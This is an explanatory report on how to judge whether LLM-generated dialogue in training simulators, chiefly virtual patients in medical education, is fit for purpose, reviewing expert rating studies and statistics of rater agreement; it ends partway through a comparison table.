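# Evaluating whether dialogue generated by large language models is fit for purpose in training simulators

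## What a training simulator needs from its dialogue

A training simulator is a device, a program or a staged situation that reproduces the main features of a task and responds to what the trainee does. People use it to practise where mistakes do little harm. Flight simulators are the familiar example, but in many jobs the task is largely a conversation. A doctor works out what is wrong with a patient, a counsellor gets a reluctant client talking, and an emergency call handler gets an address from a panicking caller. A simulator for such work has to supply the other person, whom the trainee encounters mostly through dialogue.

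Medical schools have long hired standardized patients, people trained to play a patient for teaching or examinations. *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to the physicians Howard Barrows and Paula Stillman and dates its beginnings to the 1950s. The field's professional guidelines, *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017), give 1964. National licensing examinations in Canada and the United States later adopted the method. Under Barrows's definition, a skilled clinician should be unable to detect the performance. *Healthcare Simulation Dictionary* (Lioce, Lopreiato and colleagues, 2025) prints that definition alongside another, under which the portrayal must be repeatable and vary only with what the learner does. A convincing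 performer who gave each student a slightly different story would meet Barrows's definition but not the other.

A virtual patient is software that plays the same part. Its developers used to write every line in advance, but now a large language model (LLM) often writes them during the conversation. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates replies to the text it receives. Other professions have borrowed the technique, so this report uses "simulated character" to mean any person an LLM plays in a training simulator, medical or not.

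Cost is the clearest reason for the change. *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 85% of custom-built virtual patients had cost more than $10,000 per case and taken over 16 months to produce. The paper's LLM patients, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, cost an average of $0.51 per conversation. The comparison somewhat favors the LLM patients, because the cost per conversation leaves out the work of writing and testing the case. But $10,000 would buy nearly 20,000 conversations, so the LLM patients would still be cheaper even if that work added a lot to their cost.

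Teachers also want students to be able to practice repeatedly. *Practice before the stakes are real*, an August 2026 newsletter from OpenAI, which sells language models, profiles three teachers who use them. Andrew O'Malley built a virtual patient at the University of St Andrews because standardized patients need people, rooms, coordination and money, and the timetable allowed students too little practice. Doyle Srader, who teaches conflict resolution at Bushnell University, has students argue with ChatGPT's voice mode because role-play between classmates tends to collapse into nervous laughter. The students can restart as often as they like.

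Variety also takes little effort to add. Cook's team turned one complaint, such as a chronic cough, into three patients by changing what the patient wanted: one hoped to avoid tests and new drugs, one worried about paying, and one was anxious and pushed for more of everything.

### How a generated reply comes about

The dialogue starts from a case sheet, the written facts and instructions that define whom the LLM plays and what that person knows. Trainers give human performers a similar sheet. Lewis and colleagues list its contents as the situation and backstory, medical history, mood and manner, symptoms to act out and cues to respond to. In the virtual clinic that Borckardt, Henninger-Borckardt and colleagues (2026) tested in *Knowledge Acquisition, Case Discussion, and Engagement in Health Professional Students*, teachers fill in a form that covers age, personality, communication style,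 main complaint, medications and allergies, among other things, and has a field for further directions that students never see.

When a session starts, the software sends this text to the LLM, with instructions to stay in the role and add no clinical information from outside the case. The trainee asks a question by voice or keyboard, and the software sends it to the LLM with the conversation so far, so that the LLM can keep its answers consistent. The LLM uses all of this to write a reply, which the patient on the screen speaks.

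An LLM builds a reply piece by piece rather than looking it up, and it chooses each piece partly by chance. Raising a setting called temperature increases the role of chance. Borckardt and colleagues set it at 0.7. Harada (2026), in *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, used a lower setting of 0.2 for a Japanese virtual patient. At either setting, the same question can get different wording on different days, and occasionally different facts.

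Facts are most likely to differ when the case sheet doesn't specify them. No teacher can anticipate every question, and if a student asks about the patient's work or pets, the LLM will usually make up an answer if the sheet doesn't give one. A detail that the case sheet neither states nor rules out is an unsupported addition. Later replies tend to build on these additions because they are now part of the conversation, so a patient can give consistent answers about a job that isn't in the case sheet.

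### Dialogue written in advance and dialogue generated live

Older virtual patients mostly follow a decision tree, in which the trainee picks a question from a menu and the program plays the answer attached to it. Borckardt and colleagues note that such conversations are constrained and can feel scripted. But because the script is finite, a physician can review every line, correct the wrong ones, and know that students will hear nothing else.

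Evaluators cannot check every line of live dialogue in advance, because the lines do not exist until a trainee asks for them. They can only read a sample. Suppose a teacher reads 300 replies picked at random and finds no faults. A standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number checked, lets the teacher be 95% confident that the true fault rate is no higher than 1%. If a consultation runs to 20 replies and faults occur independently, a 1% rate would still put at least one fault in about 18% of consultations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the faults are and who hears them.

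Even this reassurance covers only questions like those in the sample, and beginners may ask strange questions that a tester with twenty years on the wards would not think of. It also covers only the software that the teacher tested. If the supplier switches to a newer LLM, the 300 clean replies are evidence only about the old version.

Standardized patients also speak live. Lewis and colleagues expect trainers to use rehearsal and correction to prepare them for unforeseen questions, and no one asks to review beforehand everything they might say. But the trainer is working with a person who understands the purpose of the exercise and can say afterwards that something went wrong.

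Designers of LLM patients can also limit how much the LLM generates during a session. In the system Borckardt and colleagues tested, teachers wrote the medical record, test results and answer key beforehand, so a stray remark from the simulated patient could not change the laboratory values or the marking. For the conversation itself, the system relied on standing instructions that told the LLM to keep to the case. The developers did not use software to check each reply against the record.

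### Fitness for purpose

If evaluators can check only a sample of the dialogue, the most they can conclude is that it is good enough, which means little unless they specify the use. Engineers who build simulations met this problem long before LLMs. The Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), a US guide for people who build and use military simulations, ties a simulation's credibility to its "fitness for the intended use". The current rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), separate the three jobs named in the title.

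Verification determines whether a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world, "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

Verifying a virtual patient with chest pain means checking whether the conversation matches the symptoms, history and temperament on the case sheet. Validating it means comparing the conversation with real patients who have chest pain, in the respects that matter for the exercise. A virtual patient can pass verification but fail validation, because an LLM can accurately follow a badly written case sheet. Accreditation is then the decision by someone, such as a course director, to let second-year students practise on it.

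Under the Department of Defense rules, that decision is never a general approval. The paperwork must identify the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria and the known limitations, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. The statement of intended use must be detailed. For example, a virtual patient might be intended for second-year students to practise asking about chest pain on their own, with a teacher reading the transcripts the following week and no marks given. If any of these details changes, the evidence may no longer be enough. Fitness for purpose therefore means being good enough for one stated use with stated trainees.

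In educational testing, too, specialists no longer call a test valid in itself. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the results, and that evidence for it strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and learners from which it came. Its analogy is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it raises many false alarms and leads to needless biopsies, but the same test remains useful for monitoring men whose cancer has already been found and treated. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (2022) likewise warns that evidence for using an exam to give feedback does not carry over to using it to decide who passes.

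### From sound replies to better work

Two frameworks from educational testing help determine what evidence a given use requires. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed five sources of evidence in 1989. In Cook and Hatala's summary, these are the content of the test, how people respond and raters rate, the internal consistency of the scores, their relation to other measures, and the consequences of using them. This is a good checklist but offers little guidance on where to start. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument, and Cook and Hatala describe the four inferences it must defend. The score has to capture the performance (scoring). It has to represent performance across the range of possible test tasks (generalization) and then performance in real life (extrapolation). That performance has to justify the resulting decision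 (implications). An evaluator writes down the assumptions behind each inference and tests the shakiest first.

Kane's framework concerns tests of people. Ratings of a simulator's dialogue need a longer argument, because the thing rated is the software and the thing anyone cares about is the trainee. Spelled out, the chain looks something like this:

1. The raters' scores reflect how good the replies they read really were.
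2. Those replies are typical of what trainees will hear, including trainees who ask clumsy questions.
3. Conversations made of such replies get trainees to do what the exercise is for, such as asking, listening or calming someone down.
4. Doing it makes them better at it in the simulator.
5. The improvement carries over to real work or an independent test, which educators call transfer.

Each claim can fail while the ones before it hold. Experts may admire a simulated patient's replies, but the third claim fails if those replies are so forthcoming that students never have to ask a second question. Or students may improve steadily by learning that the software rewards short, explicit questions, then find that frightened people on a hospital ward do not respond to them in the same way. Cook and Hatala point out that performance in a simulator is nearly always a stand-in for performance in practice.

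Most research on generated dialogue stays near the top of this list because ratings are quick to collect and learning trials are slow. Cook and colleagues gathered four of Messick's five kinds of evidence for the scales they used to rate their virtual patients, leaving out evidence of consequences. Jaffri, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Technologies in Professional Healthcare Training*, propose evaluating in stages, from technical consistency through safety and educational effectiveness to retention and changed behaviour, and making no claims about outcomes until the later stages are done. The plan is untested, and they present it as a proposal. The order still seems right, if only because finding a failure early avoids the expense of a trial.

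### Realism, accuracy and appropriateness

The first claim in the chain is about "good" replies, and a reply can be good in at least three ways. Realism is how closely the dialogue resembles what real people say in the situation being simulated. Simulation specialists often call this "fidelity", although Lioce and colleagues note that not everyone treats the two words as synonyms. Fidelity also includes things like equipment and surroundings. Dialogue is accurate if it agrees with the case sheet and with established knowledge of the field. It is appropriate if what it reveals, how hard it is and how the character behaves suit the training goal.

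In an invented example, the case sheet for a simulated patient describes a 58-year-old man whose chest has felt tight on and off for two days. He should mention that his father died of a heart attack at 52 only if the student asks about his family. He also stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets a month ago, but the sheet has no instruction about when he should mention this. The student opens with "What brings you in today?"

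Suppose the patient answers, "My wife made me come. I've had this tight chest for weeks, and my dad dropped dead of a heart attack at fifty-two, so she's in a state." The reply is realistic because people talk like this. But it is inaccurate, because the patient should have had the tightness for two days, not weeks, and inappropriate, because it reveals the family history before the student asks about it.

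Now suppose he answers, "I have experienced intermittent chest tightness for two days. My father died of a myocardial infarction at age 52." Every word agrees with the case sheet, but hardly any patient speaks that way, and he has again volunteered his family history.

Or he answers, "I am experiencing a tightness of the chest. It commenced several weeks ago." This is stilted and gets the duration wrong, but it reveals about as much as the answer to an opening question should and leaves the student to find out the rest. It is therefore the only appropriate answer of the three.

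The line "It's my chest, it's been going tight on me the last couple of days" would meet all three requirements, and a good actor given the same sheet would probably say something similar.

Harada measured a gap of this kind. The virtual patient answered a fixed series of ten questions in 100 interviews, 20 for each of five invented cases, and software compared the answers with the case facts. The patient scored 0.947 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of expected facts it stated with the share of its stated facts that were correct. In the same interviews, it disclosed an average of 0.6 items that it had been instructed to withhold, such as a diagnosis or a test result. An evaluator who looked only at the accuracy score would have passed it. The LLM was gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was old by late 2026. A current model may well disclose less, but evaluators would still need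 to measure accuracy and disclosure separately.

The qualities an evaluator measures depend on what they think the dialogue is for, and people can disagree about that. When Cook and colleagues drew up their authenticity scale, they dropped "correct", a quality earlier researchers had used to judge dialogue systems, because their purpose was dialogue, not delivering knowledge. This makes sense for medical knowledge, because real patients hold mistaken beliefs and a case sheet may call for one. If it calls for a patient who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds, a simulated patient who says so is playing the role accurately. Dropping "correct" makes less sense for the facts of the case, because a patient who misstates when the pain began can lead a careful student to the wrong diagnosis. Cook's team did check part of this separately, by asking physicians whether they could recognize each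 patient's intended preferences from the conversation.

Appropriateness depends most heavily on the intended use, and the same reply can be right in a practice session and wrong in an examination. Suppose the student interviewing the man with the tight chest runs out of ideas and asks, "Is there anything else you'd like to tell me?" He says, "Well, I did stop my blood-pressure tablets. Should I have mentioned that?" The reply is realistic and accurate. In a practice session it is also helpful, because the student gets unstuck and learns that an open question sometimes works, and a teacher can later ask why medication had not come up sooner. In an examination that awards a point for asking about medication, the reply gives that point away. The next candidate may ask the same question, hear "No, I think that's everything," and not get the same help.

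Lewis and colleagues place human performers on the same continuum. For high-stakes assessment, trainers drill them to behave in a highly repeatable way so that every candidate gets an equal chance. In ordinary teaching, they can be more flexible and respond to the learner. The variation that makes an LLM patient useful for repeated practice is therefore a liability in an examination, where an unsupported detail that nobody would notice in a practice session could mislead one candidate and not the others.

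Teachers are already moving from practice to assessment. According to OpenAI's newsletter, Srader is turning the conflict exercise into an assessment in which students choose three disputes, without knowing exactly how the simulated opponent will behave, and submit the transcript or recording as evidence of their skill. It hardly mattered if one student got a more stubborn opponent than another when the exercise was only practice, but it matters once the exercise is graded.

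## Expert rating of generated dialogue

Most evaluations of LLM patients start with clinicians, who talk to the simulated patient or read someone else's conversation with it, then rate a short list of qualities such as naturalness. The scores are usually good, but it is less certain that a different panel would have given similar scores, or that these panels would have noticed if the dialogue had been worse.

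### How a rating study is built

Cook and colleagues describe their 2025 study in enough detail to show most of the choices that expert rating involves. They produced 60 conversations about chronic cough or diabetes. In 48, a physician from the team typed the clinician's side, acting as an average medical student, a poor one, or a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training). In the other 12, GPT-4 Turbo played both clinician and patient. A quarter of the 48 used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the patient, for comparison. Both models are now several generations old, and a current LLM would probably score higher. The study still matters because other researchers have adopted its rating scale.

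Three internal medicine physicians rated every conversation. All three were investigators on the project, and two of them had played the clinician in 24 conversations each. They read the transcripts in different random orders and were blinded to the version of the patient, so that they could not favor the newer model just because it was newer. They still knew that every patient was software, and the two who had played the clinician might recognize their own conversations.

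Other studies do not blind their raters. In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), the four hospital physicians who tested three LLMs knew which one they were talking to. Raters' independence from the material they rate also matters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) excluded the realism ratings of one of its six clinicians because that clinician had helped write the simulated users' profiles.

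Raters who take part in a conversation judge somewhat different things from raters who read it afterwards. A reader can go back and check whether the patient's story changed during the conversation, while a participant experiences asking a question and waiting for the reply. Cook's physicians did both, and they found the experience of being the clinician hard to rate from a transcript. They had written an item about feeling engaged in the conversation but didn't score it because they never felt immersed. *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* describes a design that separates observing from taking part. Ten nursing teachers watched an AI nurse interview an AI patient, then interviewed the patient themselves, and filled in a rating form after each interview.

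Each item on Cook's scale is a statement that raters score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each number also has an anchor, a description of what it means, because without anchors raters might give different scores to dialogue they judge equally good. On the authenticity items, a 6 means that the words could have come from a human patient, and a 5 means a "very good approximation of a real conversation" with flaws that are easy to overlook. The table gives the physicians' mean score for each item and the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single rating, a measure of consistency explained below.

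| Item | What the rater judges | Mean (of 6) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | Natural wording and tone | 4.6 | 0.34 |
| Coherent | Replies fit the context and each other | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| Personal | The patient has preferences and values | 5.0 | 0.22 |
| Relevant | Replies are useful as a clinical exercise | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| Authenticity overall | The dialogue mirrors a real consultation | 4.7 | 0.34 |
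| Realness | It represents a real-world experience | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Cognitive authenticity | New information keeps changing the clinician's picture | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| Variability | The exchange seems unscripted and complex | 4.8 | 0.19 |
| Experience overall | The rater felt like the doctor | 4.9 | 0.17 |

Because the team had dropped "correct" from the scale, none of these items measures whether the patient got the facts right. "Coherent" covers only whether the replies fit together. If the patient consistently says the cough began three months ago but the case sheet says three weeks, the conversation can still earn a 6 on every item, because the scale doesn't require raters to check the case sheet.

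A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Cook's team compared one LLM with another, and human clinicians with an LLM clinician, but had no transcripts of real patients or actors, so nobody knows what a good standardized patient would have scored on the same form. The LLM patient's 4.7 would look excellent if that score were 4.9, but less so if it were 5.8.

Some researchers ask raters to choose between replies instead of scoring them. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians saw the same conversation with two alternative final replies from the patient and picked the more realistic one. Across 41 pairs, they preferred the new simulator in 46% of cases and the old one in 24%, and called the rest a tie, but their agreement was close to zero (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.48 when the researchers counted only firm choices on topics the physicians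 felt confident about, so a rater's specialty may matter even for a question as general as realism.

Another option is to give raters a task with a right answer. *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* had experienced clinicians score simulated patients on a standard depression scale. Their scores differed from the programmed severity by 5.8 points on average. Unlike a naturalness rating, this comparison can show that something is wrong, though it doesn't show whether the patients sounded real.

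### What Cook's physicians found

The mean score for overall authenticity was 4.7 out of 6, slightly below the anchor for a very good approximation. Three physicians also marked the features that detracted from each of the 60 conversations, giving 180 assessments. In 52% of these, the patient was wordy or chose odd words. The patient was overly agreeable in 31%, repeated the question as part of the answer in 26%, and gave in too easily to the clinician's suggestions in 19%. In 18%, the patient was neither offended nor confused by a clinician who performed badly. The most common positive feature was a patient who stated a preference or challenged a recommendation (59%).

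Conversations with the resident scored clearly higher for overall authenticity than those with the poor student, by 0.69 points. The difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the matched cases was only 0.42, and its margin of error included zero. Cook's team attribute the student's low scores partly to the simulated patient, which was unfazed by bad questions and volunteered what the student had failed to ask, and partly to the physicians' acting. Beginners are the people who will use a training simulator, so a panel that reads only competent interviews will overrate the dialogue they get.

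The team also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the transcripts three times. Its mean rating for "humanlike" was 5.6, a full point above the physicians' mean. Within each run it gave most conversations similar scores, but those scores changed from one run to the next. The team suspects that GPT's ratings were generous because it was rating its own output.

### How consistent the ratings are

The ICC for overall authenticity was 0.34, meaning that about a third of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between conversations and the rest was noise. Combined with the ratings' standard deviation of 0.7, this gives one physician's score a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way. If one physician gives a conversation a 5, its true score could be from about 4 to the top of the scale.

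Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a single rating has reliability r, the mean of k ratings has

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.34 and three raters, the reliability of the average rating is 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes about eight raters. For the item about feeling like the doctor, which has an ICC of 0.17, reaching 0.8 takes twenty raters.

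Some papers report the reliability of a single expert's ratings, and others report the reliability of the average across experts. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) gives both for three experts who graded students' interviews, with 0.58 to 0.66 for one expert and 0.80 to 0.85 for the mean of all three. The same grading therefore looks middling or good depending on which range is reported. Cook's figures of 0.17 to 0.40 are for single ratings, so they look worse than they should beside a paper that reports averages.

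The formula also assumes that extra ratings cancel out the noise, but whether they do depends on where the noise comes from. Cook's team had played each case twice with each type of clinician. For the authenticity and experience items, differences in how strict the three physicians were accounted for at most 5% of the variation, while differences between repeat performances of the same case accounted for at least 60%. Some of that variation between performances comes from the software, because the physicians who typed the conversations noticed the patient behaving differently the second time. But it could also come from raters applying the scale differently from one day to the next, and the analysis can't separate the two. If the software is responsible, having eight people read the same transcript will not help much, and the evaluator needs more conversations per case.

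Cook and colleagues lean towards blaming the software for the inconsistency, but a later study suggests that the raters deserve more of the blame. BaHammam (2026), in *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients*, applied the authenticity items to 16 transcripts of dental students interviewing two patients played by GPT-4o. As the only author and rater, he scored every transcript twice, two weeks apart. The two rounds agreed with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The transcripts had not changed, so the inconsistency came entirely from the rating. This result comes from one rater in one field, but Cook's team could not run the same test because they had reworded their criteria between their two rounds of rating.

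These problems don't affect the average rating much. The three physicians in Cook's study gave overall means of 4.8, 4.8 and 4.6, so they had almost the same opinion of the patient in general, but they couldn't reliably tell which conversations were better than others.

### When almost every score is high

An ICC depends on how much the conversations differ in quality as well as on how careful the raters are. Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the real quality of the conversations also has a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.5. If every conversation is decent and the real variance is only 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.17, even though the raters are just as careful. Scores show a ceiling effect when they bunch at the top of a scale because they can't go any higher.

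In Elhilali's study, four physicians each held three short interviews, one each with Grok 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and rated them on seven statements from 1 to 5. Of the 84 ratings, 67 (80%, though the paper reports 81%) were a 4 or a 5. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.165. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on how to rank the three models was no higher than 0.19 for any statement. One physician gave Claude 3 Opus an average of 2.7, far below the others' averages for it. Each model played only one case, so even a solid difference between models might have come from the case.

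The many 4s and 5s may mean that the patients were good, or that the form made high scores too easy to get. Mixing in some deliberately poor conversations would help to tell which, because if the panel also gave those a 4, its ratings would be a poor measure of quality. Cook's team suggest something similar for their ratings of feedback, and including GPT-3.5 Turbo was a step in that direction.

Physicians in *DischargeBench* (2026) rated how well LLMs explained hospital discharge instructions to a simulated patient, and they too agreed more on the level of quality than on ranking. Their agreement on the general level was 0.87, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.21. A course director deciding whether a simulated patient is good enough may need raters to agree only on level, provided that they would have marked down a bad one, but a developer choosing between two versions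 needs them to agree on ranking. Agreement on ranking can be completely absent, as in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), where pairs of annotators scored 12 practice-examination dialogues. The ICCs were 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence, so two scores for the same dialogue were hardly more alike than scores for different ones.

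Yes-or-no judgments run into the same trouble, and simple percentages hide it. Suppose two raters each check 100 replies and each flag five as unrealistic, but not the same five. They agree on 90 replies out of 100, which sounds impressive. But two people who each say "fine" 95% of the time would agree on 90.5 by chance alone. Kappa subtracts chance agreement from actual agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

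(0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

If the same raters had split their answers evenly between "fine" and "unrealistic" and still agreed on 90 out of 100, chance would account for only 50 of those agreements and kappa would be 0.80.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it becomes noticeable once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. Many researchers now use Gwet's AC1 instead, or AC2 for scales with several points, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays close to the raw percentage agreement. In the example with the five flags each, AC1 is 0.89. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, and that the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", do not fit AC1.

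The choice between AC1 and kappa depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the example, AC1 reflects the raters' agreement that nearly all the replies are fine, while kappa reflects their complete lack of agreement about which ones are faulty. Kappa is therefore more relevant to someone who plans to fix the faulty replies.

In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, the same experts appeared reliable on one task and unreliable on others. Their kappa was 0.84 for classifying what students were trying to do with each question, 0.31 for judging whether the simulated patient had revealed the right amount, and near zero for judging whether the patient had kept to the script. The experts had accepted almost every reply, and kappa can be low when ratings vary so little, even if the raters usually agree.

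### Two studies with high scores and high agreement

Two studies from 2026 built simulated patients to test LLM doctors, not to train people. Both had experts audit the simulated patients first.

In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three clinical psychologists rated 46 psychiatric interviews from 1 to 5. The simulated patient scored 4.85 for realism of symptom descriptions, 4.65 for realism of conversation and 4.72 for fidelity to its profile (the study's case sheet). Agreement between the raters (AC2) ranged from 0.86 to 0.92.

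Those agreement figures are less impressive than they look. The study's version of AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, counting a one-point difference on a five-point scale as 94% agreement. If two raters each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every interview, their AC2 would be about 0.94, provided the calculation covered all five points of the scale. The psychologists certainly did better than chance, but AC2 is a poor way to show it when ratings are this high.

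The reported scores also obscure a disagreement among the three psychologists, because each score is the mean of their majority votes. For fidelity, two of them gave averages of 4.87 and 4.75, while the most experienced gave 3.93. The plain average of the three is 4.52, but the mean of the majority votes is 4.72. The most experienced psychologist had marked the patient down for denying symptoms that the profile didn't mention. Shin's team deliberately allowed such denials. Each profile contains everything needed for its diagnosis, so they treat any symptom it omits as absent. That rule is reasonable for their purpose, but the psychologist's objection has merit for a training simulator. A student will write down a flat "no" as a clinical fact and reason from it, even though the author of the case may never have decided whether the patient has the symptom.

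Two other choices probably raised the patient's scores. Shin's team left out interviews by two weaker LLM doctors that tended to repeat their questions, because the repetition might have lowered the scores unfairly, but repetitive questions are normal from beginners. The team also machine-translated the transcripts into Korean and told the raters not to penalize awkwardness that came from the translation, although awkward wording was the most common complaint in Cook's study.

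The second study, *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used simpler questions. Two senior physicians compared 32 general practice consultations with their source records. For each patient utterance, they answered yes or no to whether it was consistent with the record and whether a real patient could plausibly have said it. For each whole consultation, they judged whether the patient had kept to the assigned personality. The proportions of "yes" answers were 96.9%, 93.8% and 87.5%, with kappas of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.81, respectively.

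The kappa of 0.98 is more striking because of the kappa paradox, which makes a high kappa very hard to reach when nearly every answer is "yes". It may even be too high. With at most ten turns per consultation, the physicians can have judged only about 320 turns. If 97% of the answers were "yes", a single disagreement would lower kappa to about 0.95, and with no disagreements it would be 1. Kappa calculated from a simple count therefore could not be 0.98, so Chen's team must have calculated it some other way, and they don't give the counts. Still, these physicians agreed far more than Cook's did.

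Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Two people can look up the answer to "Is this consistent with the record?" Cook's data support this explanation. The physicians' ICC was 0.34 for overall authenticity, but it was higher when they had something definite to look for: 0.75 for whether the patient cared about cost, and 0.59 for whether the patient wanted more or less testing or treatment. They rated the same transcripts in the same round, so neither carelessness nor similarity among the conversations explains the low agreement on authenticity.

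It also matters how much dialogue raters score at once. Cook's team found long conversations hard to score when only a small part went wrong, and suggested rating shorter pieces, as Chen's physicians did. But some faults only show across many replies. Twenty polite, complete, cooperative answers in a row, including answers to rude or muddled questions, are implausible, even though one such answer is plausible. This kind of agreeableness was the second most common complaint in Cook's study.

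Even with 93.8% of replies plausible, a ten-reply consultation has a 47% chance of containing at least one implausible reply, if the faults are independent. The faults probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower this figure, but it would still be well above the 6% rate for individual replies.

### Clinical content and conversation

When raters score the medical content separately from the conversation, the content usually scores higher. In *Scaling Multimodal Agentic AI in Medical Education*, Jacobs, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a voice-based AI patient, a woman in her sixties with blood in her urine, in more than 70 UK general practices. Most of the 47 completed questionnaires came from medical students and general practitioners, some of whom answered as groups. On a five-point scale, the median rating for medical content was 4.5 in the abstract but 4.0 in the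 results table, and the median for realism was 3.0. One respondent complained that the patient answered almost every question with another question.

The physicians in Elhilali's study similarly gave high scores for coherent symptoms and believable timelines, and lower ones for emotion and for the uncertainty and forgetfulness of real patients. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), none of the six clinicians reported a factual inconsistency, but only one found the patients very realistic, while four said "moderately" and one said "slightly".

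The scores don't quite support the conclusion that LLM patients have the medicine right and only need to sound better. Anyone can notice stilted dialogue, but noticing a wrong detail requires knowing the right one. More than half of Jacobs's questionnaires came from students, and the item they scored highest was whether the symptoms were medically plausible, which they can be even when they don't match the case sheet.

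BaHammam's dental study appears to break the pattern. The overall median was 4.5 out of 6, close to Cook's result, but "coherent" was the lowest-rated item at 3.0 and "relevant" the highest at 5.0. In Cook's study, "coherent" was one of the two best authenticity items. BaHammam probably used the item more broadly. He marked coherence down when the simulated patient gave a wrong answer that could have been worked out correctly from the case sheet, and when its answers showed knowledge no patient would have. One patient, asked about "parafunctional habits", denied having any and then explained that the term covered grinding and clenching the teeth. The form had no item for correctness, so BaHammam counted these errors under coherence. The two studies' coherence scores are therefore not comparable, even though both used the same wording and six-point scale.

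His transcripts have a big advantage over most of the others because real students produced them. The students typed fragments such as "Ur birthday" and "Associated septoms?", in a language that was not their first. The patients never asked what a question meant, and often answered with everything that might be relevant. One gave a date of birth that didn't match its age. Investigators acting as students probably would not have found that fault.

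The written comments are more consistent across these studies than the scores. Cook's physicians, BaHammam and some of Jacobs's respondents all complained that the simulated patients revealed too much. The three clinicians in *AgentClinic*, who gave the simulated patient 6.7 out of 10, criticized it for wordiness and for repeating the question, two of the three most common faults on Cook's list. Mental health professionals in *PSI-Bench* (2026) described the less realistic of its simulated patients with depression as too polished, too organized and too quick to suggest solutions to their own problems. The studies used different models, specialties and scales, so these complaints are unlikely to reflect the preferences of a single panel. Developers can also use the comments to decide what to fix, which they cannot do with a mean score of 4.7.

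## Realism within a conversation: comparing generated and human speech

When physicians call a simulated patient wordy, they are comparing it with patients they remember. Researchers who have transcripts of human speech can give an LLM the same questions a person answered and compare the two sets of answers directly. This lets them measure parts of realism separately: wording, length, hesitation, emotion, and coherence over many turns.

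Experts tend to rate what an LLM patient says higher than how it says it, and developers can separate the two. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a virtual environment for testing psychiatric interviews. Its developers removed the component that controls how each patient shows symptoms. Without it, the patient could usually still repeat the facts in its health record, but it sounded like a case summary. Restoring the component substantially raised clinicians' ratings of the patient's realism.

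### Ten LLMs answering the same questions

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison for simulated patients. It uses 21 interviews about respiratory complaints from *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews* (Fareez, Parikh and colleagues, 2022), in which people played the patients. Annotators wrote a case sheet from each transcript. Ten LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral then played the same patients, and software gave them the original clinician's questions verbatim, one at a time. This produced 1,095 turns in which each LLM's reply is paired with a human reply to the same question.

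Some of the measures are simple counts. Software counted the words in each reply, measured how often the speaker reused words, and sorted every word into one of 13 parts of speech, such as nouns, pronouns and interjections ("oh", "um"). Another program labelled each reply as neutral or as expressing a particular emotion.

Comparing meanings is harder, because two people can say the same thing in different words. Usually, a program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari's team used it to compare each generated reply with the human one. They also compared each reply with the question before it, to see how closely patients' replies relate to what the clinician has just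 said. They ran both comparisons with two embedding programs, one trained on clinical text and one for general use.

| Measure | Human | Closest LLM | Furthest LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 12.9 | 13.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 89.7 (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| Interjections per reply | 1.12 | 0.96 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.48 (Mistral Small) |
| Similarity of reply to question, clinical program | 0.841 | 0.874 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.902 |
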